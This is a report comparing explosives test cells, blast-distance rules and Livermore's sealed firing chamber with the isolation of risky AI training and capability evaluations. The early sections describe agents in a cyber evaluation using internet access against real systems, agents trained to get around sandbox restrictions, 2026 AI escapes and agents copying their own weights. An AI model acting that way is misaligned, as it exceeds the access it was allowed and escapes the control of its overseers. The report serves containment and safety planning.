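# Blast-resistant test cells as a precedent for isolating high-risk AI training and testing runs

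## Test cells for explosives and high-risk AI runs: what is being compared

A test cell is a room or enclosure that contains or directs the effects of an explosion while engineers test something dangerous inside it. Explosives laboratories and rocket builders have used test cells for decades, or cleared ground when no wall could withstand the blast. They run the test from a protected place, with nobody near the test article, which is the charge or engine being tested. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, now have a similar problem. Some of their training and testing runs can affect computers and people outside the company, and in 2026 several did. How much these developers can learn from test cells depends on what each kind of test can release.

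### A firing at Los Alamos

*Built to blast* (Gibson, 2025) describes one firing at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Engineers placed ten huge blocks of reinforced concrete around a stainless steel container with an explosive charge inside, then laid a steel panel and sandbags across the top. This blockhouse was meant to catch fragments and keep hot metal out of the nearby hills. Laser probes measured how the explosion developed. High-speed cameras filmed the charge at more than 300,000 frames a second from a concrete bunker below the firing site, using portholes and mirrors so that the blast would not destroy them. Everyone at the site sheltered in the same bunker.

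The steel case exploded violently, though Matt Holmes, a team leader, had expected it to crack apart without much force. The blast threw the concrete blocks out of position, flipped the heavy roof and dug a shallow crater where the charge had stood. Before anyone climbed back up, the firing leader scanned the site with ordinary surveillance cameras.

The blockhouse was wrecked, but the test still succeeded because the people were sheltered separately and the instruments had taken their readings. "We're making predictions, but we don't know," Holmes said. The team wanted to learn where an accident turns dangerous, so it could not know beforehand how much protection the test would need.

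The method also involves keeping people away from the test. According to NASA, at the old Rocket Lab of what is now its Glenn Research Center, a yellow light flashed at a test cell whenever pressurized propellant tanks were in use. Guards closed off the immediate area and nearby parking lots as the firing approached, and a horn sounded just before the engine lit. Staff from elsewhere on the site needed the test engineer's approval to enter the test cell areas.

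Tests with larger quantities rely on distance instead of walls. In 2026 NASA began blowing up tanks of liquid oxygen and methane at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to find out how big an explosion the new generation of rockets could cause. The control room was 1.6 miles from the first tests and was to move to 4 miles for the larger ones, which use up to 20,000 pounds of propellant. Operators controlled the valves from an on-screen diagram, and three arrays of pressure sensors, spaced evenly around the blast, sent data over fiber-optic lines.

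### What an explosion sends out

*Hazards of Chemical Rockets and Propellants Handbook* (Jensen, 1972) defines an explosion as the release of a great deal of energy from a small space almost at once. The Department of Defense's *Defense Explosives Safety Regulation 6055.09* (2025) lists the effects of the most violent class of explosives as blast, fragments, heat, and ground shock with cratering.

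Engineers measure blast chiefly as overpressure, the rise in air pressure above normal as the wave passes. The pressure jumps almost instantly, falls back, and dips below normal before it recovers. Damage depends on the height of the jump and also on how long the pressure lasts, so engineers track the impulse too, which is the area under the curve of pressure against time. A wall has a harder time than open ground, because the wave piles up as it reflects. Trombetta (2021), in *Quick Reference Guide for Terms Used in Air Blast Research and Experimentation*, gives a formula for a moderate blast that strikes a rigid surface head-on:

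P_r = 2P_s × (7 + 4P_s/P_0) / (7 + P_s/P_0)

Here P_s is the overpressure of the arriving wave, P_r the overpressure on the wall and P_0 the normal air pressure. If the arriving wave has an overpressure of half an atmosphere, the overpressure on the wall is 1.2 atmospheres, more than twice as much, so a cell designed from open-air figures will be too weak.

An explosion can throw both primary fragments, which are pieces of the test article, and secondary fragments, which are pieces of anything else, such as a wall. At Los Alamos, the primary fragments came from the steel case and some of the secondary ones came from the blockhouse, so a barrier that fails can add to the hazard.

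It matters a great deal whether the material detonates or only burns fast. In a detonation, a shock wave drives the reaction through the material faster than sound travels in it, at between 2,000 and 9,000 meters a second. In a fast burn, called a deflagration, heat carries the reaction forward more slowly than sound. Trombetta notes that confinement raises the pressure and the rate of reaction, and can turn a deflagration into a detonation. Jensen warns that rocket propellants, which are meant to burn, may also detonate under unexpected conditions.

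To compare such different materials, engineers use TNT equivalence, the weight of TNT that would produce the same blast. An explosive can have different equivalences for peak pressure and impulse, and both can change with distance. For liquid oxygen and liquid hydrogen, Jensen reports an equivalence of about 0.07 close in, where the overpressure exceeds roughly 15 pounds per square inch. The equivalence is about 1 over a wide middle range and about 2 very far out. A hundred pounds of that propellant would therefore act like about 7 pounds of TNT near the tank and about 200 pounds at a great distance. The reaction lasts longer than TNT's and never reaches the same peak. For liquid propellants in general, how well and how quickly they mix before ignition matters more than which propellants they are.

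Those figures, from 1972, are why the Eglin tests start with shots of C-4, an explosive with a well-understood blast, as a reference for the methane tests. Even in a field this old, the numbers behind the safety rules come from detonating the material and measuring the blast.

### Three kinds of AI run

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Developers produce and examine the weights in three kinds of run, and what could escape differs greatly between them.

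In pretraining, a program shows the model stored text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. The predictions are used only to calculate the error. The model sends no messages and runs no code, so it has no means of using the computers around it, though they may be on a network. If the developer pauses the run to try the half-finished model on live tasks, that trial is a test and has the same risks as other tests.

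In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. To train an agent, meaning a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, developers have to let it use tools while it learns. The agent writes and runs code, normally inside a sandbox (a restricted computing environment), and may also search the web or call other software. Its actions can therefore have effects outside the sandbox, such as when a command reaches somebody else's machine or data is sent where it should not go. If the model scores higher by getting around a restriction, training also makes it more likely to do so again.

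OpenAI appears to have singled out this kind of run as a concern. According to *The Price of Safety Claims* (2026), a blog post on the company's August 18 announcement, OpenAI paused part of its frontier reinforcement learning so that its alignment, safety and monitoring standards could catch up with what its models could do.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Publicly released models usually refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task, so testers may ask for a version with reduced safeguards. Agreements that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow developers to hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers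 may also add capabilities. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation to match what a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents used it against real systems, according to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for a time.

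An evaluation can also release dangerous information, which reinforcement learning on programming tasks, for example, mostly does not. If the test asks for a method of causing mass harm and the model supplies one, the transcript creates an information hazard, a risk that arises because information spreads. One careless person with the file could spread it, even if the model never escapes.

Safeguards are also sometimes weakened outside formal tests. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a warning from researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that AI companies have often not deployed safeguards on the models they run internally.

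Capability evaluations and reinforcement learning with tools are the runs that resemble test firings. In each, the developer makes the model do something that could cause harm and cannot be sure beforehand how far it will go. An evaluation with the safeguards off comes closest because its purpose, like that of the test firings at Los Alamos, is to provoke the worst case. Australian government guidance of November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, makes a similar distinction. It classes as higher-risk any cyber test in which the model has code execution, tools, credentials or networks, or in which the testers have reduced or disabled its safeguards. Pretraining is more like storing explosives, where nobody intends to set anything off but there is a lot worth stealing.

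Theft is the danger all three runs share. The weights are a file on the developer's machines throughout each run, and copying them leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. A thief can run the model without the developer's monitoring and try to train away its safeguards. A partly trained model is worth less to a thief than a finished one, though the difference may be small late in training.

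### Keeping the effects in and keeping thieves out

"Isolation" here can mean containing the effects of the test article or keeping thieves out, and writers on AI do not always say which they mean.

At a firing site the same barricade can serve several purposes, because a person who stays outside the cleared area can neither get hurt nor interfere. An AI developer, however, can do well at containing an agent and badly at preventing theft or interference by people, or the reverse. A data center that could withstand a hostile state's hackers would do little to restrain an agent that the developer had itself let in and given working passwords and internet access. A perfect sandbox would not stop an employee from copying the weights from the storage system next to it. Some measures help with both aims, such as a tight limit on how much data can leave the building. The aims also overlap when an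 agent copies its own weights to an outside machine, which would be both an escape and a theft.

Proposals for regulating AI training already cover theft in some detail. *Certified Safe* (2024) would have a regulator certify data centers before it authorizes training, with security levels that could reflect the resources of the attackers each center can resist. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) points to a five-level security scale from the research organization RAND and judges that, as of September 2024, no company had reached the third level. The test cell adds little on theft because it is a precedent for keeping effects in, so the comparison should be judged by whether it helps with containment.

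### Comparisons with other dangerous work

People have already compared AI development with most other hazardous industries, and nuclear power is a common choice. *Taking control* (2023) proposed that, before running critical experiments, developers should have to show that their practices keep risk below an acceptable level. Its model was the US rule that a reactor may add no more than 0.1% to the cancer risk of people living nearby. Belfield borrowed the safety case, a structured argument that a nuclear plant's operator must make to show that the plant is safe. Belfield also suggested that regulators might one day approve frontier training runs in advance, as they do rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

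The comparison with biology has had the most practical effect. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) recounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took inspiration for its AI safety levels from the biosafety levels of microbiology laboratories, and specified measures for each level that had to be in place before training. *Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI* reviews the US biosafety manual for its relevance to AI laboratories. The manual's main principle is to match containment to risk, and to err toward more protection than needed when there is too little data to judge the risk. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Rasmussen (2026) made the same comparison as satire, retelling the year's AI escapes as leaks of novel viruses and asking how long the public would let such laboratories regulate themselves.

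A 2023 opinion piece in Breaking Defense drew on aviation, where most testing is routine work to make sure a system is safe to use. This is closer to approving a finished product than to containing one under test. *Downwind of the Labs* (2026), by Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, offers a closer parallel to test cells. It likens the 2026 incidents to chemical accidents that drift over a town, because the companies whose systems the models entered had never agreed to bear the risk. Mogull advises isolating agents as if they were adversaries and planning for a "blast radius" that extends beyond one's own organization.

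Computer security also uses explosives as a metaphor for isolated testing. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-44* describes "detonation chambers", isolated environments in which an organization opens a suspicious attachment or runs an untrusted program to see whether it is malicious. This is the right idea for high-risk AI runs, because any harmful behavior occurs where it can do no damage. But detonation chambers are meant to judge software quickly, whereas an AI developer may need to keep a model working in isolation for weeks and then wants to take it out and use it.

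A brief search of the web, research preprints and the news found no detailed comparison between blast-resistant cells and AI runs, though one may exist. Biology is the obvious alternative precedent, because a virus, like a copied file, can multiply after it escapes, while an explosion cannot. The test cell's advantage as a precedent is the long experience of using it to cause the worst case on purpose, with people close enough to run the test but protected from the result.

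When a developer trains an agent with live tools or tests a model with its safeguards off, which of the test cell's protections would contain the effects, and which work only against pressure, heat and flying metal?

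## The US rules on distance, walls and control rooms

The US military protects people from explosives mainly by keeping them far away, and it builds walls where it lacks the land. Its main rulebook is the Defense Explosives Safety Regulation 6055.09, formerly DoD Manual 6055.09. Engineers who design blast-resistant rooms follow UFC 3-340-02, *Structures to Resist the Effects of Accidental Explosions*. The Department of Energy, which owns Los Alamos, has its own explosives safety standard, DOE-STD-1212-2019. The military regulation shows the reasoning behind such rules well because it gives the formula for each distance and the damage to expect there.

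### A table made from accidents

Before 1909 the United States had no recognized rule on how far explosives should be from other people, and large quantities often sat close to towns. The Department of Defense Explosives Safety Board's *Approved Protective Construction* (2020) traces the first rule to July 1909, when Colonel B.W. Dunn, the chief inspector of a bureau for transporting explosives safely, called for changes in how explosives were stored near railroads. A committee of manufacturers then studied 135 accidental explosions, involving up to 900,000 pounds of explosive, to find how far serious structural damage had reached. Its December 1910 report proposed the distances that became the American Table of Distances.

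The military adopted the table only after a disaster. On July 10, 1926, lightning struck an explosives store at the Navy's Lake Denmark depot in New Jersey, and the explosion spread to other stores. It killed 21 people and seriously injured 51. The blast injured people 3 miles away and broke windows as far as 5 miles away. In 1928, a joint Army and Navy board recommended that both services follow New Jersey's explosives law, which already included the American table. Congress made the board permanent that year, and it is now the Explosives Safety Board.

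In 1945 the board compared the table with 66 accidents since 1910 and found some of its distances too short for military explosives. The table also let a site halve its distances if it built a barricade, a mound or wall around the explosives store. By 1948 the board had concluded that the halved distances did not give reasonable protection to homes and public roads. The current regulation allows no reduction in either distance for a barricade. A barricade can stop fast, low-flying fragments, but the regulation does not count it as protection against the blast that reaches a house.

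Testing has also shortened some required distances. The Navy noticed that a new type of earth-covered store survived at Lake Denmark while the buildings around it exploded. The services later tested such stores at full scale, using up to 500,000 pounds of explosive in Idaho in 1945 and 1946. Between 1974 and 1992, the minimum spacing between earth-covered stores standing side by side fell by more than two-thirds.

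The services still collect this kind of evidence. After an accident, they must tell the board how far away glass broke, where fragments landed and where each casualty was standing. The Department of Defense wants these reports unclassified when possible, so that industry and friendly governments can learn from them. The first table of distances drew on 135 incidents, while AI developers have only a few to work from so far.

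### Distance and weight

The modern rule is known as quantity-distance, because it sets the required separation from the weight of explosive present:

D = K × W^(1/3)

D is the distance in feet. W is the net explosive weight in pounds, which is the weight of explosive that contributes to the blast, excluding casings and other inert parts. K is a factor that depends on how much risk the Department of Defense will accept for whatever stands at that distance.

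The cube root reflects how blast scales. A charge twice as long, wide and high weighs eight times as much and produces the same peak pressure at twice the distance. At K = 40, a 1,000-pound charge needs 400 feet (40 × 10, the cube root of 1,000), and an 8,000-pound charge needs 800 feet (40 × 20, the cube root of 8,000). A site with room for only half the distance can have only an eighth of the explosive.

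Engineers refer to a distance by its factor, so "K24" means the distance at which K = 24. The table lists four of these distances, with the peak overpressure at each in pounds per square inch (psi).

| Factor | What the distance is for | Overpressure | 1,000 lb | 8,000 lb | Damage to an ordinary building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K9 | Related explosives work, with a barricade | 12 psi | 90 ft | 180 ft | Close to total destruction |
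| K18 | Related explosives work, without a barricade | 3.5 psi | 180 ft | 360 ft | Half its replacement cost or more |
| K24 | People controlling a remote operation; quieter public roads | 2.3 psi | 240 ft | 480 ft | About 20% of its replacement cost |
| K40 | Inhabited buildings; busy public roads | 1.2 psi | 400 ft | 800 ft | About 5% of its replacement cost |

K is the part of the formula set by policy. People doing related explosives work may be as close as K9, where an accident could kill them, while people in offices and homes must be at K40 or farther. At K40, a 1-by-2-foot window facing the explosion still has an 85% chance of breaking, and larger ones almost certainly will. Reducing the chance to one in a thousand for a pane 2 feet square requires K328, which is more than half a mile for 1,000 pounds of explosives. Above 250,000 pounds, the factor for inhabited buildings rises to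 K50, where the overpressure is 0.9 psi.

Before anyone can use the formula, they need to know what kind of explosive they have. The regulation puts explosives in Class 1 and sorts them into six hazard divisions:

- **1.1:** the whole quantity can explode at once.
- **1.2:** items explode one after another, sometimes for hours, and throw fragments.
- **1.3:** the main danger is a large, fierce fire.
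- **1.4:** the danger is a moderate fire, with no significant blast.
- **1.5:** the material is very hard to set off but can still explode all at once.
- **1.6:** the items are so insensitive that fire, slow heating or a bullet causes nothing worse than burning.

The figures in the table are for division 1.1. Planners also treat division 1.5 material as 1.1 and, with few exceptions, anything stored alongside 1.1. Division 1.3 material, such as some propellants, usually burns, but the regulation treats it as 1.1 in an underground chamber because tight confinement can make it detonate.

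Planners also have to add together the weights of two separate stacks of explosive if the second goes off soon enough after the first for their blast waves to merge. For side-by-side stacks, this applies when the second goes off within 4 × W^(1/3) milliseconds of the first, where W is the weight of one stack in pounds. For 1,000-pound stacks, that is 40 milliseconds.

### When fragments set the distance

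The formula covers only blast. Planners must use whichever effect needs the most distance, and for modest quantities that is usually fragments. The regulation counts a fragment as hazardous if it strikes with at least 58 foot-pounds of energy, roughly that of a 10-pound weight dropped from 6 feet. The fragment distance is the distance at which only one such fragment lands per 600 square feet of ground.

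The default fragment distance for more than 450 pounds of division 1.1 explosive is 1,250 feet. An inhabited building must therefore be at least that far from 1,000 or 8,000 pounds, even though the K40 blast distances are only 400 and 800 feet. For ordinary buildings that hold explosives, blast determines the required distance only above about 30,000 pounds, where K40 reaches 1,250 feet. A site can use a shorter fragment distance if the board has approved a test or analysis supporting it.

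The regulation's separation distances do not allow for a rocket motor that ignites and takes off. The motor may fly far beyond them, but the regulation requires planners to disregard its range because no practical separation would be enough. Such a motor is the closest thing in these rules to an AI agent because it moves under its own power, and distance does not make information harmless either.

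### Walls where land is short

A circle with a radius of 1,250 feet covers about 113 acres, and many sites don't have that much room around every building. Keel's *Delivering Energetic Materials Manufacturing Facilities* lists three strategies for designers: separate the hazards by distance, use an already approved design, or design protection for the particular site. The last takes the most analysis because the designer has to show that the building protects people as well as the full distance would.

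The design manual divides protective buildings by purpose, as Luna explains in *Protective Construction Design Roadmap*. A shelter protects people and property from an explosion outside. A barrier stops one explosion from setting off another. A containment structure reduces the effects of an explosion inside it but, unlike a sealed chamber, need not hold them all in. An ordinary explosives room has strong concrete side and back walls and a weak outer wall that blows out. The room needs that opening because an indoor explosion loads the walls first with a brief shock that reflects around the room, and then with hot gas, whose pressure lasts much longer unless the gas can escape.

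A wall's required strength depends on what it protects. A wall that protects people may typically bend no more than two degrees at its supports in an explosion. Designers can allow more bending if the wall protects only equipment or only has to delay the spread of an explosion.

They also add 20% to the charge weight, so a wall facing 80 pounds of explosive has to withstand 96. Because blast distances scale with the cube root of the charge weight, 20% more explosive pushes a given pressure out only about 6% farther. The 20% is a reasonable allowance for small errors when the designer knows the material and has weighed it. It would not cover an explosive twice as powerful as expected, so rocket propellants, whose TNT equivalence is hard to determine, are harder to design for.

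Many older Army munitions buildings have 12-inch reinforced concrete walls, called substantial dividing walls, between their bays. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Guide for Evaluating 12 Inch Substantial Dividing Walls* (1991) gives a method for working out whether these walls protect people running a remote operation nearby. Its worst case is a 3.44-ounce piece of an 8-inch artillery shell traveling at 4,450 feet a second. By the guide's calculation, 11.7 inches of concrete will stop it, so a 12-inch wall is just thick enough.

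Blast is harder to stop because it goes over the wall and around the open front of the bay. Blast breaking through the wall is not a concern if the remote operation uses no more than 15 pounds of explosive, at least 3 feet from the wall. According to the guide, the pressure that spills around the wall will be the limiting factor in most cases. As a result, some Army plants had to move their operators several bays away and keep the bays in between empty during remote operations. Sandbags or extra supports can strengthen a wall but don't reduce the blast that goes around it.

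The board has been reconsidering how much protection these concrete walls give, although they have been in use for generations. Its 2020 paper corrected the record of past tests on them and noted that new research had prompted a re-evaluation of the guidance.

### A building with its control rooms inside

Nevels's *Protective Construction for Personnel in Operations Buildings with Varying Explosives Hazards* describes a research building with two wings of explosives bays and, between them, four control rooms, a workshop and a mechanical room. Concrete walls divide the bays, but the common corridor has only light metal-framed walls. The installation put up the building without the board's approval, on the understanding that its commanders would accept the extra risk. Once the building was finished, the leadership decided not to accept that risk, and engineers had to find a way to make the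 building comply.

The original plan was to run several remote operations at once, with the operators for each one at least K24 away. For three operations using 6, 32 and 80 pounds of explosive, that meant 44, 77 and 104 feet. By that measure, each operator was far enough from each charge, and several concrete walls stood in between to stop fragments.

The plan failed because K24 is an open-air distance. Outdoors, a blast wave weakens as it spreads in every direction, but inside a building, walls reflect it and corridors channel it, so the pressure can stay high much farther away. In a computer model, operators in one of the rooms were exposed to more than the permitted 2.3 psi. The plan also did not account for the fireball from burning explosives.

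Nevels's solution was to restrict what could happen in the building at any one time. It now has three permitted ways of working:

| | Explosives allowed | Where people may be |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work, division 1.1 | 80 pounds in total, in two rooms of Wing B, and none in any other bay | Operators only, in two of the control rooms |
| Remote work, division 1.3 | 14 pounds in total, in two rooms of Wing A, and none in any other bay | Operators only, in the other two control rooms |
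| Hands-on work | 80 pounds in each wing, and none between the wings | Throughout the building |

For the first of these, Nevels modeled an explosion in the bay closer to the control rooms and designed for the highest pressure and the highest impulse found anywhere on the control-room wall, applied across the whole wall at once. Nobody had drawings of the steel reinforcement inside that wall, so Nevels checked its resistance to bending using the lightest reinforcement found elsewhere in the building. Nevels checked its resistance to shear using both the lightest and the heaviest, because a stiffer wall can put more force on its edges. The wall passed both checks. The control rooms still needed blast doors that could withstand a peak of 4.04 psi, hung so that an explosion would push them into their frames.

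For hands-on work, explosions in the two wings must not merge, or the building would count as holding 160 pounds. With the 20% margin, each wing is treated as holding 96 pounds. At that weight, blasts from stacks placed end to end would merge if they came within about 26 milliseconds of each other. In two separate models, the blast takes 60 and 64 milliseconds to cross between wings, so each wing can be counted on its own.

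Because the installation built first, it could no longer run different operations at once, and its director had to sign a memorandum accepting the risk that one accident could damage several programs. The store that served the building lost 75% of its capacity because its dividing walls did not meet the latest guidance, so planners had to treat its four bays as one.

Nevels recommends getting approval before building and, where possible, putting the control rooms outside. With operators in a separate building, K24 would have been enough protection from the blast, although they would still have needed protection from fragments. The site would not have needed blast doors and could have used much more division 1.3 material. The current regulation addresses the original mistake. It requires an analysis if operators are in the same building as the operation, at any distance, or if they are closer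 to it than K24 or 88 feet, whichever is greater. The 88-foot minimum is greater than K24 for charges under about 50 pounds.

### Which work has to be remote

The rules allow some explosives work to be done by hand, as in Nevels's building. The Department of Defense requires the responsible service to assess the risks of every new or modified operation and to decide on that basis whether the work must be done remotely. The service must consider how easily the material ignites, how much there is, how fast and hot it burns, what could set it off, how well the available shields and clothing work, and how many people are exposed.

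If the assessment finds an unacceptable risk from an accidental explosion or flash fire, the service has to protect the people involved. They may be exposed to no more than 2.3 psi of overpressure and to no fragment with 58 foot-pounds of energy or more. A little above that pressure, at 3 psi, about 3% of people would suffer a minor eardrum rupture. Heat must not cause second-degree burns, and there is a formula for how long a person can safely be exposed:

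t = 200 × q^(−1.46)

Here t is the time in seconds and q is the heat reaching the person, in kilowatts per square meter. At 10 kilowatts per square meter a person has about 7 seconds, and at 20 about 2.5. Distance alone may not meet all of these limits. If fragments could reach people beyond K24, the service has to add more distance, a wall or some other control.

The rules are stricter for deliberate explosions, such as test firings, than for accidental ones. If the service decides that such a test needs shielding, the shield must stop every fragment, not only the energetic ones, and the noise must meet a military hearing standard. The stricter rules make sense because the explosion is a planned part of the test, whereas an accident may never happen.

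The general policy, for both remote and hands-on work, is to expose as few people as possible to as little explosive as possible for as short a time as possible. Before using a facility, its operators must state the maximum number of people and amount of explosives allowed in it, broken down by room where appropriate.

### Approval before work starts

An installation must send its plans to the Explosives Safety Board for approval before it builds an explosives facility, or an ordinary building within range of one. It must also do so before changing an existing facility in a way that increases the hazard, such as by adding explosives or people, or starting a more dangerous kind of operation. The plans must show the distance to everything within range, including public roads and power lines, how many people are in each place, and the explosive weight in each hazard division. If the site depends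 on protective construction, the plans must also describe how the engineers designed it and what they assumed.

Luna notes that a military engineering center with expertise in blast reviews the design calculations but has no power to approve them. The safety office of the service concerned, such as the Army or Navy, must approve the design first, and then the board must. On private land, according to Keel, a different authority, the Defense Contract Management Agency, oversees contractors who handle explosives.

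This is the nearest thing in explosives safety to Belfield's suggestion that regulators might approve frontier training runs in advance, but the board approves a site for certain kinds of work within certain limits, rather than each firing. Once Nevels's building had its three permitted ways of working, the staff could run one experiment after another without asking again, as long as they kept to those three. An AI developer could work under a similar arrangement, provided somebody could say what to limit.

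Military commanders can depart from the rules for compelling operational reasons, but they must formally accept the added risk and record how they have reduced it. A temporary waiver normally lasts no more than five years, with a review at least every two years. The official who grants it must have authority over the money and staff needed to fix the problem. Long-term exemptions need a review at least every five years.

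New construction that breaks the rules needs an exemption from the head of a military department, such as the Secretary of the Navy. In November 2025 the Department of Defense revised its rule on compensatory measures, such as evacuating people or temporarily reducing the amount of explosive. A site that relies on these measures alone still needs the exemption.

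## An indoor explosives chamber at Livermore

The Contained Firing Facility is a sealed concrete chamber at Site 300, the explosives test site of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California. Engineers designed it to hold in everything an explosion produces, unlike the containment structures in the military design manual. Even so, smoke from a test explosion in 2021 reached a room with 15 people in it.

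### Why the shots moved indoors

The laboratory has tested explosives at Site 300 since 1955, and for decades it did so mostly in the open. Its most important experiments there are hydrodynamic tests, in which explosives crush a mock nuclear weapon so hard that the metal flows like a liquid. A substitute metal replaces the plutonium, so no nuclear reaction can start, but the debris may include toxic beryllium and slightly radioactive depleted uranium. Without underground nuclear tests, weapon designers rely on these experiments to check their computer models.

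The open-air shots met the environmental rules of the time, but the laboratory wanted to be able to continue if the rules tightened. Science & Technology Review's *Contained Firing Facility* (1997) describes the chamber as an "insurance policy". Planners also expected new houses less than a mile away. According to *60 Kilograms High Explosive Containment with Multi-diagnostic Capability* (Simmons and Sueksdorf, 1998), the chamber would eliminate a shrapnel zone 4,000 feet in radius, or about 1,150 acres. Simmons and Sueksdorf put the cost at $49.7 million, or $52.8 million with operating funds. The laboratory also expected to lose the use of the existing firing building for 28 months. With the chamber, the laboratory would produce about a tenth as much solid waste, largely because shots would no longer contaminate a gravel firing table.

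### A room that has to survive every shot

The chamber measures about 16 by 18 meters and is 10 meters high. Its working limit is 60 kg (132 pounds) of high explosive, but the designers planned for a blast equal to 94 kg of TNT. *Calculating Contained Firing Facility (CFF) explosive firing zone* derives that figure by counting 60 kg of a typical high explosive as 78 kg of TNT (60 × 1.3) and adding the usual 20% margin.

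The chamber's main structure had to remain elastic, springing back to its original shape after each shot, whereas a wall built for an accident may bend permanently because it has to work only once. The concrete is 1.2 meters thick in the walls, 1.4 in the ceiling and 1.8 in the floor. Charges explode above a 150 mm thick steel firing surface set into the floor. Replaceable steel plates protect the concrete from fragments traveling at up to 1.5 kilometers a second. The engineers chose mild steel for the plates because it costs about half as much as armor and resists penetration about 85% as well.

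The engineers preferred a rectangular room for the large chamber because it was cheaper to build, gave crews a convenient workspace, and fitted around the cameras and X-ray machine already on the site. A sphere would have withstood the blast with less material, and the laboratory uses one for smaller shots, a 10 kg firing tank pictured in Newswise.

Before building the chamber, the engineers tested parts of the design at quarter scale. In 19 firings over a section of floor, the concrete stretched ten times more than it safely could. The engineers tried several cushions between the charge and the firing surface, but only the cheapest, a rubber material like a doormat, worked.

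The team also built a quarter-scale model of the chamber and set off 16 charges in it, at 25% to 125% of the scaled limit. Pastrnak, Baker and Simmons (1995), in *Measurements of a 1/4-Scale Model of an Explosives Firing Chamber*, report that the reinforcing steel stayed elastic but the concrete cracked in the ceiling and one wall. The gas pressure left after the blast peaked at 18 psi, slightly below the predicted 21 psi, but blast pressures away from the charge averaged 2.8 times the prediction. The team suspected that the sensors were at fault, because it had covered them with electrician's tape to protect them from the heat.

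The designers responded to the cracks by adding reinforcement. The concrete gives the chamber its strength, but a thin steel liner on the inside keeps gas from escaping through hairline cracks. The liner seals the chamber except where doors, cables and instruments have to pass through it.

The chamber door was open in four of the model tests, which simulated a charge going off while a crew was setting it up. The pressure at 22 points outside ranged from 0.1 to 70 psi. The architects needed those figures to protect people in the offices and locker room, who would have no part in the experiment.

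### Proof firings above the limit

Before the laboratory could use the finished chamber, it had to show that the chamber could withstand more than its working limit. It planned to fire a 75 kg charge, which was 25% above that limit and slightly above the design blast. In *Structural Instrumentation of the Contained Firing Facility*, engineers from WJE describe installing sensors in the chamber during construction to check how the structure behaved.

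The laboratory fired five charges of C-4 in aluminum cases between March 26 and April 26, 2001. They weighed 15, 30, 60, 75 and 35 kg, in that order. The last was the most like a normal experiment in its size and position in front of the X-ray machine.

The chamber leaked. Zalk (2006) reports in *Metals Analysis Results for the Structural Qualification Test Series (SQTS) 01* that carbon monoxide monitoring had found possible leaks at five places: the camera room, two passages for cables and equipment, and both doors. A gasket in the camera room had let dust through during the 60 kg shot and perhaps during the 75 kg shot. After the final shot, white powder lay across the door seals. The crew had improved the equipment door's seal by then, and airborne aluminum dust beside that door fell from 226 micrograms per cubic meter after the 75 kg shot to below the detectable level after the final one.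 The final shot's smaller charge may account for some of that drop.

A chamber can therefore be strong enough and still leak. Esparza, Stacy and Wackerle (1996) describe testing a 10 kg steel vessel at Los Alamos with water pressure and two explosions at the full design charge, and testing separately for air leaks. It also helps to set the pass criteria beforehand. Crocker, Haroldsen and Stofleth tested another steel vessel at 125% of its design load and then at 100%. To pass, it could not stretch more than their calculations predicted, deform much further on the second shot, or suffer damage that affected its use.

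Before putting a model in a sandbox, an AI developer could likewise attack the sandbox harder than it expects the model to. But a proof test covers only the kind of load the testers apply. The Livermore tests raised the amount of explosive but did not include the plastics and foams that later experiments would bring into the chamber.

### One shot, from loading to re-entry

An experiment can take a year to prepare. *Ramrods Shepherd Hydrodynamic Tests*, an article in the laboratory's magazine, describes the job of the "ramrod", the person who coordinates an experiment from the first design meeting to the final data. About a month before firing, the ramrod completes a report listing the type and amount of explosive and the timing of every instrument. The crew then assembles the experiment and its mirrors, lamps and film holders in the chamber, and works through a checklist for the openings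 in the chamber walls.

Everyone leaves the chamber before the shot, but some people stay in the building. The ramrod, the designer and the operators watch the last preparations from a control room in the same facility. Nevels advised against this arrangement where there is a choice. Other staff may be in nearby instrument rooms. All of them depend on the chamber's seals as well as its walls for protection.

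The chamber needs openings for the instruments that record the explosion. The high-speed cameras are in a room under the chamber, and mirrors around the experiment reflect the image down to them through sealed ports in the floor. This keeps the cameras out of the way of the fragments, so only the mirrors are destroyed. A machine on the other side of the chamber wall sends X-rays in through a port. The X-rays can pass through more than 30 centimeters of steel, and thick aluminum plates shield the film that records them.

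The firing system detonates the charge once the spinning mirrors inside all the cameras are synchronized. The X-ray flash lasts about 60 billionths of a second, and the experiment is over in about 100 millionths of a second. The seals had to hold much longer, because in early shots the hot gas took 80 to 100 seconds to lose nearly two-thirds of its pressure.

Once the gas has cooled, dampers open and fans blow in fresh air, about ten times the volume of the chamber. Scrubbers and fine filters clean the exhaust. The first people to re-enter wear protective clothing and collect the film and the remains of the experiment. The crew then washes the walls and floor with water, which it filters and reuses. If the charge fails to explode, the design provides for robots to disarm and remove it.

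During the 2001 proof firings, two employees wore air samplers for the first re-entry, one inside the chamber and the other in the entrance. From the sampler results, Zalk estimated that as little as 10 milligrams of beryllium per kilogram of material in the chamber could expose people at re-entry to more than 0.2 micrograms per cubic meter of air, the level at which federal rules require protective measures.

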